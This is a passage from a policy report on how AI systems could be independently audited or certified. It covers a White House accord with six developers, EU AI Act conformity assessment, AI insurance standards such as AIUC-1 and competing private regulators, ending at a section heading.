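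A White House task force oversees the next steps. It formally adopted its charter in October, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). On 3 December its members met the six companies and agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to hire the outside auditor, form the internal team, and announce a plan and timetable for the technical controls, as Stan reports. They will also "aim to" hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by 31 January 2027, when their minimum internal standards are due, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That article does not name any auditor appointed by the six companies.

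### What the accord leaves open

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what counts as independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both keep their promise to hire an auditor but get audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was judging, or agree on a scope so narrow that it excluded the main risks. The developer might then learn little from the audit, and customers might mistake a limited finding for an endorsement of the whole system.

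The companies have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, but Mascellino reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The outside auditor reports to the board committee, and Mascellino mentions no duty to publish the findings or penalty for ignoring them. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories did accept that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

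Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and has certified the management system of Anthropic, one of the six companies. Stricter rules on qualifications would probably bring Schellman business and keep out some of its competitors. Still, anyone can check her criticism by looking at whether the accord defines independence. Brundage and colleagues had also called for auditors to disclose conflicts of interest, months before the companies signed.

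Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a working auditor, makes the related argument that a credible market would protect auditors who do the job properly from competitors who do not. The author again has an obvious interest, but the argument follows from the same adverse selection that makes customers want audits. An auditor who spends four months inside a company cannot match the price of one who spends a week, and a company that only has to show it has hired an auditor has little reason to pay for the longer audit.

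### Who could do the work

Desai argues that an audit needs expertise in both auditing and AI, and that neither qualifies a person to judge every part of an AI system. Accountants know how to test a company's controls, weigh evidence and sign an opinion, but few could design a test of whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. AI researchers could design that test, but most have never audited how a company makes decisions.

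Brundage and colleagues propose mixed teams under a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole opinion. An accounting firm might lead the audit and examine how the company decides to release models, while AI researchers test the models, security specialists try to break into the network and biologists assess the risk of biological weapons. Company auditors already work this way when they ask actuaries to check what a business owes in pensions. Desai mentions an early commercial example from the American Institute of CPAs and AIUC, which combines a SOC 2 examination with a certification that includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Its scope is narrower than an audit of a whole frontier developer.

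Mixed teams can blur responsibility. The lead auditor might sign off on a subcontractor's audit without understanding it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this risk and think a personal signature from the lead auditor would help, citing evidence that such signatures have improved company audits. Conflicts of interest are also hard to avoid, because many AI experts own shares in the companies that need auditing. Under the proposal, lead auditors could hold no direct stake in the developer, and other team members would have to disclose theirs. People who had recently left a developer could still do narrow technical jobs. Universities could supply more staff, since many graduate students and researchers have the technical skills and would welcome the income.

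In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered how to address the shortage of skilled people by turning AI assurance into a profession. It planned to form a group of interested organisations to lay the groundwork, starting with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills practitioners need. It also planned to work on what information developers should share with outside assessors, and to set up an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

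A recognised qualification would help buyers who cannot judge an auditor's skill, and a professional body could expel members who broke its rules. The main argument for waiting is that audit methods are immature. A certificate of competence in tests that soon become obsolete could give buyers false confidence, and strict entry rules could exclude the independent researchers who discover new faults. Brundage and colleagues try to meet both concerns with tiers of accreditation. Everyone accredited would need basic knowledge of AI, audit methods and ethics, and could add specialist endorsements in subjects such as cybersecurity. People without accreditation could still take part, but only in limited roles such as technical analysis.

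### Overseeing and protecting the auditors

Accreditation shows that an auditor was competent when it qualified, but not that it did a particular audit well. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. This body would set standards and inspect audits, perhaps by having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access. It could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. It would be a non-profit outside the civil service, so that it could pay enough to attract experts, but a government would have to approve its standards. To make it harder to capture, several governments could appoint its board members, many of whom would come from outside both the AI and audit industries.

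Governments would probably have to pass new laws to create such a body, which could take years. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies, investors, insurers and charities pay for independent reviews of audit quality and publish the results. Governments could also require audits before they buy AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence, though this would not cover developers that don't sell to them.

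Honest auditors may need protection as well as supervision. A developer might suspend a researcher's account for trying to break its safeguards, or sue an auditor whose critical report hurt its share price. Most AI auditors have far less money than the companies they would examine, so they might refuse to audit the riskiest systems, where an outside check is most valuable. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours, which are legal protections for people who test in good faith. They would cover only those who followed accepted practice, handled confidential material properly and disclosed faults responsibly. Developers could offer much of this protection immediately by promising in their contracts not to retaliate.

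A safe harbour that was too broad would remove the threat of damages, one of the signer's main reasons to be careful. Brundage and colleagues warn against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm. The law could avoid this gap by stopping a developer from suing over an honest but unfavourable report, while still letting a hospital claim damages for a careless favourable one.

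## The case for certifying AI systems as products

The second view of AI attestation is that AI systems should go through a process similar to the one for lifts and high-risk medical devices. In the European Union, a manufacturer must show that a lift meets written safety requirements before selling it, an outside body checks the work, and public authorities can take a dangerous lift off the market. These rules are meant to work before something goes wrong, whereas a hospital that claims damages for a careless audit does so afterwards.

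### Why check a product before sale

The best argument for checking AI systems before sale is that they affect people who never chose them. An employer buys software to sort job applications, but the applicants suffer if it wrongly rejects them. Most will never find out why they were rejected, and they cannot choose another vendor. Langenbucher points out that even in a competitive market, a company may find it cheaper to sell a poor product and risk lawsuits than to pay for an outside check. A legal requirement takes away that choice, whereas careless vendors can opt out of voluntary audits.

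A product with a stated purpose is also easier to judge than a company's safety culture. For example, an assessor can check whether recruitment software ranks equally qualified men and women alike, and how often it misreads a CV.

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the most developed attempt to regulate AI systems as products. It borrows the EU's system for product safety. The provider of a "high-risk" system, meaning the company that develops it and sells it under its own name, must meet requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Before selling the system, the provider signs a declaration that the system complies and attaches the CE mark, which also appears on toys and chargers.

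### Which systems need an outside assessor

Under the EU AI Act, an AI system can count as high-risk for two reasons. It may be, or be part of, a product that already needs an outside safety check under older EU law, such as some medical devices. Or it may have one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which cover eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. A system in one of these areas can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it does only a narrow or preparatory task, unless it profiles people. The provider decides whether its system is exempt and must document that decision.

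The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who assesses a high-risk system. Outside assessors under the Act, most of them private, are called notified bodies because a national authority examines their competence and independence and then notifies the Commission and the other member states.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric system that fully follows the official standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
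| Biometric system if standards are missing or the provider follows only part of them | A notified body |
| System for any other use in Annex III, such as hiring or exam marking | The provider |
| AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever the law on that product requires |

Biometric systems here include those that recognise faces at a distance, sort people by sensitive characteristics or infer their emotions. A provider that needs a notified body may choose any one. If police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use the system, a public supervisor assesses it instead.

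When a regulated product contains AI, its existing safety assessment also covers the AI requirements. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip an outside check if it follows official standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can skip the check only if it also follows standards that cover all the AI requirements.

Jacobs, Kuch and two colleagues (2026), all from Germany's national accreditation body, criticise this reliance on older laws in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. They argue that the older laws sort products by risks that have little to do with AI. A product might need no outside check because it is mechanically harmless, yet contain software that behaves unpredictably. The AI in it would then fall outside the high-risk rules unless it also had one of the uses in Annex III. They also doubt that procedures designed for other products are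 suited to assessing AI.

### Standards and the presumption of conformity

The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, but it does not specify how accurate or robust. Technical committees work out these details. The Commission asks the European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard, which becomes a harmonised standard when the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

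A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity: authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider that uses another method has to show that the method is good enough. If harmonised standards are not available, the Commission can write common specifications that give the same presumption.

This division of labour lets legislators set the goals while engineers update the methods. It works well for questions like the strength of a lift cable, but AI standards also have to deal with non-discrimination and other fundamental rights. Langenbucher doubts that the usual justification for leaving details to technical experts extends to such questions. Engineers can measure how often a system rejects men and women, but someone has to decide how large a difference between the two rates is acceptable.

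### What a notified body examines

A company that makes software to recognise known faces on a stadium's cameras must follow the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII* if no harmonised standard is available.

1. The company applies to a notified body and declares in writing that it has not made the same application to another. This makes it harder to shop around for a lenient assessor.
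2. The notified body assesses the company's quality management system, its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its AI.
3. It examines the technical documentation for the face recognition software. Where relevant, it gets full access to the data that the company used to train and test the software.
4. It can demand more evidence or further tests. If the company's tests are unsatisfactory, the notified body must run adequate tests itself.
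5. It can examine the trained model, including its internal parameters, only if every other reasonable way of checking has proved insufficient.
6. It issues a certificate or refuses one, with reasons. If the training data fell short of the requirements, the company must retrain the system before it applies again.

Assessors get better access to data than most outside testers of AI do. The restriction on examining the model is harder to defend. An assessor that starts with documents first sees what the company chose to write down, and may not know which questions can be answered only by examining the model. Protecting trade secrets is a reasonable aim, but the assessor must already keep what it learns confidential.

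The European Commission's *Article 31* requires a notified body to be independent of the provider and its competitors, and bars it from selling consultancy services that could compromise its judgement. An accounting firm that wanted to advise AI companies and certify their products would therefore have to give up some of its business. A notified body must also have permanent access to staff who understand the relevant kind of AI.

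### The certificate and later changes

The certificate names the provider, identifies the system, gives the conclusions of the examination and states any conditions. It must contain enough information for others to evaluate whether the system complies.

The European Commission's *Article 44* limits a certificate to four years for an Annex III system and five for AI in a regulated product. The notified body can extend the certificate after a reassessment, and must suspend, withdraw or restrict it if the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider does not fix the problem by a deadline. Providers can appeal the notified body's decisions.

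An AI system can change a lot in four years, so a provider must tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance or the system's intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether to add a supplement to the certificate or require a new assessment. The stadium company, for example, would have to report the change before replacing its face recognition model. The notified body also carries out periodic audits, during which it may retest the software.

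Under the Act, any "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, even if the provider did the first one itself. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes do not count as substantial if the provider described them in advance and the first assessment covered them. The Act does not settle how large a change should trigger a new assessment. It gives that decision to an outsider for certified systems, but a provider that assessed its own system makes the first judgement itself.

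### Where the law stood in December 2026

As of December 2026, no provider had to put a high-risk AI system through these procedures. The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them days before. They will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The same regulation took machinery out of the main regime, and the Commission must write separate AI requirements for machinery, also to apply by August 2028.

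A system on sale before the relevant date can stay on sale without an assessment until its design changes significantly. This exemption covers new units of the same model as well as those already sold. A company therefore has a reason to launch before the deadline and change the system as little as possible afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

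The EU blamed the postponement partly on late standards. Langenbucher described the harmonised standards as still in development in May 2026, and the July regulation cited their "delayed availability". Two of the drafts deal directly with assessment. One, *prEN 18286*, covers how a provider manages quality, from staff competence to data and testing, according to the contents list in the version from ELOT, the Greek standards body. VDE, a German technical association that also tests products, describes the other, prEN 18285, as a framework for assessors. It sets out the stages of an assessment and the evidence needed for each requirement in the Act.

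National arrangements were late too. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule a week before the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the Act. Notified bodies cannot start work without an authority to designate them. Bodies applying for designation must use an official list of AI types to state what they are competent to assess, and that list became law only in July 2026. It includes a code for emerging technologies such as AI agents.

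Team-NB, which represents notified bodies for medical devices, warned that designation under the AI Act could not begin until the EU and member states had adopted further measures, perhaps in early 2027. Assessors would then have less than two years to obtain designation and examine every medical device that needed a certificate. The July regulation eased the problem by letting bodies that already certify such products assess the AI in them, if authorities have checked the bodies' independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

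### General-purpose models

The Act does not treat a general-purpose model as a product that needs a certificate. Only an AI system that someone builds on the model, for instance by adding an interface, can be high-risk.

Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. They must document the model, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must also evaluate it and protect it against cyberattacks. The Commission supervises these developers, but no notified body has to approve a model before release.

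Developers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet these duties. For models with systemic risk, the code calls for evaluation by qualified independent evaluators as well as the developer's own tests. It allows exceptions, for instance if a model is similar to one the developer has already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searched for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. Following the code does not give a presumption of conformity.

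One practical reason to treat models differently is that an assessor can judge recruitment software against its stated purpose, but people use a general-purpose model for thousands of purposes, many of which its developer never considered. Product certification is therefore least suited to the models that most concern Brundage and colleagues. It also makes a company that builds on a model depend on the model's supplier for information and technical access. The Act requires the two to agree in writing on what the supplier will provide, but a small software company may have little bargaining power.

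The 2026 regulation gave the Commission a larger role where one company, or group of companies, develops both the model and the system built on it. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which passes the work to a notified body acting on its behalf. The provider still pays the notified body but no longer chooses it. This currently affects mainly biometric systems.

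### The objection that providers assess themselves

Critics can fairly say that the Act provides little third-party certification. For most uses in Annex III, the provider checks its own system and signs its own declaration. This includes software that decides who gets a job interview or a loan, where the argument for protecting people who never chose the product is strongest. A CE mark on that software would mean only that the vendor considers it compliant.

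Langenbucher reports that EU lawmakers originally wanted notified bodies to check more high-risk systems, but they retreated because they did not want to rush member states into creating enough of these bodies. Defenders of self-assessment can reply that it is the normal rule for EU products, and that the provider's declaration still carries legal consequences. Supervisors can demand the documentation and order a system off the market. For systems it supervises, the Commission's AI Office can also enter a company's premises, copy its records and impose fines. A company that refuses to cooperate can face further penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

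These powers make a false declaration riskier, but supervisors mostly use them after people have used the product. A supervisor also needs a reason to investigate, and few rejected applicants will complain if they do not know that software treated them unfairly.

The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other Annex III uses without a new act of parliament. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. A lack of capacity could delay the change for a long time, because companies have little reason to train assessors for recruitment software while nobody has to hire them.

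If there are no harmonised standards or common specifications for biometric systems in December 2027, every provider of a new system will need a notified body, possibly when few are ready. Once the standards arrive, providers that follow them can assess themselves, so finishing the standards could reduce the amount of outside checking.

Standards committees also work more slowly than AI developers. A standard that prescribed particular tests for face recognition might be out of date by the time the Official Journal listed it. A standard like prEN 18286, which covers how a company organises its work, should stay current for longer, but a well-organised company can still sell inaccurate software. The product approach therefore needs both kinds of standard, and those that prescribe product tests will need replacing more often.

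None of this defeats the general case for product certification. The EU could require outside checks for recruitment software without changing the rest of the Act. But experience so far suggests that a government should have standards and assessors ready before it makes certificates compulsory.

### Who pays when a certificate is wrong

Article 31(9) of the Act requires notified bodies to take out "appropriate liability insurance" unless the state accepts liability or does the assessment itself. Langenbucher thinks this insurance more likely protects the provider than someone injured by a wrongly certified system.

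The paragraph does not specify whose claims the insurance must cover, so she looks at the surrounding law. The AI Act gives injured people no right to sue for damages, so they must rely mainly on the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which now covers software and lets them claim from its manufacturer. The directive does not apply to a notified body, because it does not manufacture the products it certifies. A separate proposal on AI liability, which the Commission withdrew in October 2025, would not have covered assessors either. On this reading, the insurance is meant to cover a provider's contractual claims against its own assessor.

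Injured people may still be able to sue a notified body under national law, but the result depends on the country. After TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, approved breast implants that contained industrial silicone, French courts held it liable and Germany's highest civil court did not.

In most cases, someone hurt by a faulty system could claim compensation from the provider, which might then try to recover the money from the notified body. That route fails if the provider is bankrupt. It also gives the notified body less reason to avoid approving too much, since a provider has no complaint about a lenient certificate until someone makes a claim against it. Deterring lax certification then depends more on the threat that the notified body will lose its designation.

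### Why Langenbucher rejects strict liability

Strict liability for assessors could fill the gap. Assessors would pay for the harm their wrong certificates caused, even if they had been careful. Legal scholars have proposed versions of this for auditors and other financial gatekeepers, but Langenbucher argues that it is poorly suited to AI.

Her first reason is that the rules are too vague. Auditors have a fairly settled idea of what makes an error in company accounts material, but experts still disagree about what makes an AI system fair or explainable. An assessor might make a reasonable judgement today and learn years later that a court prefers another definition. The outcome of a lawsuit would be hard to predict, so insurance would be expensive.

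Legislators also cannot foresee every danger. New York City requires automated hiring tools to undergo a bias audit that compares how often they select people from different groups. Langenbucher notes that this measure detects some kinds of discrimination and misses others. An auditor could therefore calculate it correctly and still fail to detect that a tool discriminates.

Her other main reason is that assessors often see only part of a system. A consultant hired to check for bias may have no access to the security controls, but customers may take the certificate as approval of the whole product. The developer could prevent a security failure more cheaply than the consultant, so it makes more sense to hold the developer responsible.

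This last argument is weaker for notified bodies, which examine a system against all the Act's requirements and can demand the training data. A law could also limit strict liability to faults within the certificate's scope. The problem of vague rules would remain, at least until there are detailed standards. None of her reasons would excuse a careless assessor, and the Act is least clear about whether an injured person can sue one for negligence.

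### Public methods, short certificates and a committee

Langenbucher would rely more on public disclosure and on rules for assessors. Assessors would publish their general testing methods and standards. For each system, they would issue a short certificate or score showing what they had tested, without revealing how the company had met the requirements. This would protect trade secrets while letting other experts criticise the methods. If a weak test is easier to spot, an assessor that uses one is more likely to damage its reputation.

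If assessors published their methods, one that had developed a better test would lose some of its advantage over competitors, and the whole profession might settle on an early method before anyone knew whether it worked. Langenbucher accepts both drawbacks because secret methods would make bad assessments almost impossible to identify. Developers might also tune their systems to pass a published test. Assessors could reduce that risk by explaining how a test works but keeping the exact questions private.

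She would also hold other AI assessors to accreditation and independence rules like those for notified bodies. At present, a provider that does not need a notified body can get help with its self-assessment from a consultant who is neither independent nor accredited. New York City's law requires an independent auditor, but the auditor does not need a licence or other credential.

Langenbucher's last proposal is that the client have something like an audit committee for AI, ideally made up of independent directors, to which an assessor could report problems without going through the managers responsible for them. Some companies have started to give this work to an existing committee, such as Citigroup's technology committee. One review of company disclosures found that 40% of the companies had put at least one board committee in charge of AI oversight in 2025, up from 11% a year earlier.

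An AI committee would also have to translate between engineers, lawyers and managers. Suppose an assessor reports that a hiring tool is fair because it selects the same share of men and women. The tool could still wrongly reject qualified women more often than qualified men, and the company's lawyers might be more worried about that. Somebody on the committee has to know enough to ask which kind of fairness the assessor tested, but Langenbucher warns that directors who are both independent and knowledgeable about AI are hard to find.

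## The case for insurers and licensed private regulators

The third view of AI attestation is that AI systems should be checked by organisations that lose money, or their licence to operate, if they get it wrong. Some supporters would rely on insurers, and others on private regulators licensed by a government. An insurer has to pay whenever an AI system it covers causes a loss within the policy, while a notified body that wrongly approves a system may never have to pay the people the system harms.

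### How insurance can reward accurate tests

Suppose a software company sells an AI agent that handles refunds for online shops. An insurer thinks the agent has a 4% chance each year of causing a $5 million loss, so it expects to pay an average of $200,000 a year in claims. It adds 25% for costs and profit and charges $250,000 a year.

The insurer then offers a discount to companies whose agents pass a $40,000 assessment, because it believes those agents have only a 2% chance of causing such a loss. The discounted premium is $125,000. Even after paying for the assessment, a company that passes saves $85,000 in the first year, and it might spend some of that on repairs to make sure it passes.

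The insurer's own result depends on whether the assessment was right.

| Real yearly risk | Result | Premium | Expected claims | Left for the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Pass | $125,000 | $100,000 | $25,000 |
| 4% | Pass, wrongly | $125,000 | $200,000 | −$75,000 |
| 4% | Fail | $250,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| 2% | Fail, wrongly | $250,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |

A lenient assessment costs the insurer $75,000 a year for every risky company it lets through, whereas a certifier that sold no insurance would collect its $40,000 in every row. The insurer can also gain from being too strict, as the last row shows, but only if the safe company has no better offer. A competing insurer with a more accurate test could win that customer with a lower premium.

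A certifier can profit from leniency if somebody else pays the claims. An intermediary that earned a 15% commission on a $125,000 premium would make $18,750 if a risky company passed, and nothing if the company failed and took its business elsewhere. An insurer also has no financial reason to test for harm that its policy excludes or that victims cannot trace to the AI agent.

### AIUC-1

The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025, is trying to build a business on this idea. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that independent bodies, not Toyota alone, crash-test cars. AIUC also cites as precedents Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company and Underwriters Laboratories, which grew out of the insurance industry.

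AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for AI agents, covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and risks to society, according to Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, the notes to a podcast with another co-founder. Testers run thousands of simulated attacks on the agent. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Fieldguide, Inc* (2026), a certified company must undergo these attacks every quarter and have its operational, legal and technical controls reviewed every year. The certificate covers a specific system or product, so AIUC-1 resembles product certification.

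Outside firms carry out the audits. According to Sensiba, which is one of them, the others are Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind. Sensiba also says that AIUC updates the standard every quarter. Certified companies include the legal AI company Harvey, the coding tool Cursor and, more recently, KPMG, which had one of its agents tested.

In February 2026, ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became the first company with a live insurance policy backed by AIUC-1, according to AgentInsured's *AIUC-1 and the ElevenLabs milestone*. AgentInsured compares the cover to insurance for employees. AIUC arranges insurance through Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers share risks, and according to the podcast notes, "the tester has skin in the game".

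That conclusion depends on who pays the claims. If insurers at Lloyd's pay them and AIUC earns fees and commissions, AIUC's incentives are closer to those of the intermediary in the example. The insurers could stop backing AIUC-1 if certified agents caused larger losses than expected, but they might need years of claims to be sure that was happening.

AIUC also combines several roles that other certification schemes keep separate. It writes the standard and accredits the auditors, whereas a national accreditation body accredits firms that certify against ISO 42001. An AIUC-1 auditor writing for the Cloud Security Alliance says that AIUC's own team also finds gaps and helps the client fix them. This may well make the client's agent safer, but it also gives AIUC an interest in the client passing the test after following its advice.

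AIUC has partnered with the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), which represents a more established profession. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the two announced a joint offering in October 2026 and called it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. It combines AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination, so the customer gets both repeated tests of the agent and an opinion from an accounting firm that is accountable to its profession. Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AIUC-1 audits, welcomed the offering but warned that assessors would still have to show that they are independent.

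### Insurers are excluding AI from ordinary policies

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so an ordinary liability policy might cover a loss caused by an AI tool simply because nothing excluded it. This began to change in January 2026, when the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). The broadest version excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI.

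In July, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes said in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions. She expected insurers to adopt them soon, but nobody would know how widely until customers renewed their policies. In September, most insurers' policies still did not mention AI and the market was split on whether to cover it, according to a think-tank report described in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). By November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) found exclusions spreading through both general and professional liability policies. The head of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to *Broad AI Exclusions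 in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026).

An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to test it, so for now this trend weakens the case for relying on insurers. The exclusions may also create customers for specialists such as AIUC. Lyons points out that insurers excluded hacking from ordinary policies about twenty years ago, and a booming market in separate cyber insurance followed.

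Insurers need records of past losses to price AI risks well, but they have few. They may not be able to borrow much from cyber insurance either. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risks to insurers, says standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents (Hinton, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, 2026). AIUC has asked the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, to support a common way of classifying AI incidents and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because they are more frequent than disasters and can reveal the same weaknesses.

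### Regulators that compete for customers

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed another way to put the checker's business at risk, which they developed further in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license several private regulators, which could be companies or non-profits. Every AI company in the market would have to buy services from one of them, but could choose which one and switch later.

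For example, a government might require that hospital chatbots leak patient records in fewer than one in 100,000 conversations. One regulator might make its clients install software that blocks suspicious replies, while another might make them keep the records on a separate system. The hospitals' suppliers would choose the regulator whose approach was cheaper or easier to follow. If a regulator's clients kept exceeding the limit, the regulator would lose its licence and all its business.

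Hadfield and Clark want governments to set goals because elected governments should decide how much risk the public accepts. They want private regulators to choose the methods because competition should reward better and cheaper ones. A private regulator would have more power than the auditors that Brundage and colleagues propose, since it would write the technical rules as well as check compliance with them. It would also have more freedom than a notified body, which judges systems against requirements others have written.

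### California's law and other bills

California has adopted a modest version of this idea. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney). The law creates a category of AI auditor called an independent verification organisation (IVO). A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria for becoming an IVO and the procedures for suspending one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

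When the agency sets the criteria, it must consider an applicant's expertise, conflicts of interest and independence. An IVO may charge a market rate to the company it assesses, but the fee may not depend on the result. Every year, the IVO must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

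SB 813 lacks two essential parts of a regulatory market, since no company has to hire an IVO and the state sets no outcomes for AI systems to achieve. An earlier draft went further and would have had a state commission publish two sets of standards, one for legal compliance and one for systems well above the minimum (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026). The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not have enough expertise in every industry that uses AI. The final law has no commission and leaves the work to the agency, which must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

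The committee's analysis also covers proposals elsewhere. Two of them would make outside checks compulsory for the largest developers.

| Measure | Who would do the checking | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | IVOs designated by the state, if a company chooses to hire one | Law since September 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor every year, for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Through the legislature and awaiting the governor's signature in July 2026 |
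| Great American AI Act | IVOs licensed by a federal centre, which developers would have to retain twice a year | Discussion draft in June 2026 |

Ohio also had a bill for IVOs, and Connecticut had a pilot programme. TechNet, a trade association that opposed SB 813, warned that developers could face conflicting standards in different states. A federal licence would avoid that problem and give the government more power over auditors, since the federal draft would let the centre discipline them and refer their findings for enforcement.

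Independence may be harder to achieve than these rules suggest. METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models to investigate an attack on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI* notes that OpenAI provided the access free, and that METR used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. Few non-profits could easily pay for that much access themselves. Under SB 813, the agency must consider whether an IVO has any "operational" dependence on the company it assesses, so it will have to decide whether free access on that scale counts.

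### Protection from lawsuits in return for certification

If certification is voluntary, developers need a reason to seek it. SB 813 originally offered legal protection. The law firm Pillsbury described certification under the 2025 version as a possible affirmative defence, so a developer could defeat some claims by showing that a licensed body had certified its model. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also proposes legal protection for developers that opt in, covering claims over customers' misuse of their models.

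Supporters of this bargain argue that a developer cannot know in advance what precautions a court will consider reasonable. A jury may judge the developer years later, knowing what went wrong. Specialists could set clearer rules beforehand, and developers that followed those rules could release useful products without fear of an unpredictable lawsuit. Protection might also persuade developers to allow outside inspections that no law requires. Protection limited to misuse has a further justification, because a developer has less control over what criminals do with a model than over the model itself.

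The main objection is that people harmed by a certified system could lose their compensation, and the developer would have less reason to do more than certification requires. Suppose extra monitoring that costs $40,000 a year would cut the refund agent's yearly risk from 2% to 1%. With full liability, the monitoring saves an average of $50,000 a year in damages, so it is worth buying. If certification blocks half of all claims, the monitoring saves only $25,000 a year, and a developer that cares only about profit will skip it. The certifier could require the monitoring, but only if it knows about the risk.

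The bargain also undermines the case for insurance. Developers buy liability insurance because people can sue them, and insurers test AI systems because they pay the claims. Developers with broad legal protection need little insurance, so insurers have little money at risk and little reason to test. A government that wants insurers to test AI systems should therefore be wary of offering such protection.

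As a compromise, the law could let an injured person overcome the protection by proving that the developer was careless, or remove it from a developer that hid evidence from its certifier. California chose a weaker protection than either of these. Under the final SB 813, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, so a developer can mention the audit in its defence but a court can still find the developer liable. This protects victims better than the 2025 version would have, but gives developers much less reason to volunteer.

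### Would competing regulators become lax?

A company that can choose its regulator may choose the most lenient one, as borrowers have been able to do with credit rating agencies. Hadfield and Clark reply that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because each would have to achieve the outcomes the government sets to keep its licence.

That reply works well for outcomes a government can measure. A government could count leaks from hospital chatbots and soon notice if one regulator's clients had more than the others. Catastrophes are too rare to compare regulators this way. If one regulator's clients together had a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, they would have about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. If another regulator's clients had a 0.1% yearly chance, the figure would be about 99%. Both regulators would probably have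 a perfect record after a decade, so the government would need some other measure, such as near misses or the results of its own tests.

The government also has to pay regulators in a way that encourages good testing. *Both eyes open* (2023) uses a game-theory model to show that paying them only when they catch unsafe behaviour can leave them little reason to develop better tests, because AI companies learn how hard the regulators are looking and adjust their behaviour. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money if the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. This again requires the government to be able to check some of the work itself.

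The small number of frontier developers makes the problem worse. Only six companies signed the White House accord, and a regulator with two of them as clients could hardly afford to lose one. Closing a bad regulator would also be difficult if the few others had no spare staff. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* adds that at least some of the expertise would probably come from the industry. It suggests requiring staff to sell their shares in AI developers, barring developers' recent employees from regulators' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff from the industry. These measures would reduce personal conflicts of interest, but the regulator would still need to please its clients.

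### Losses larger than the insurer

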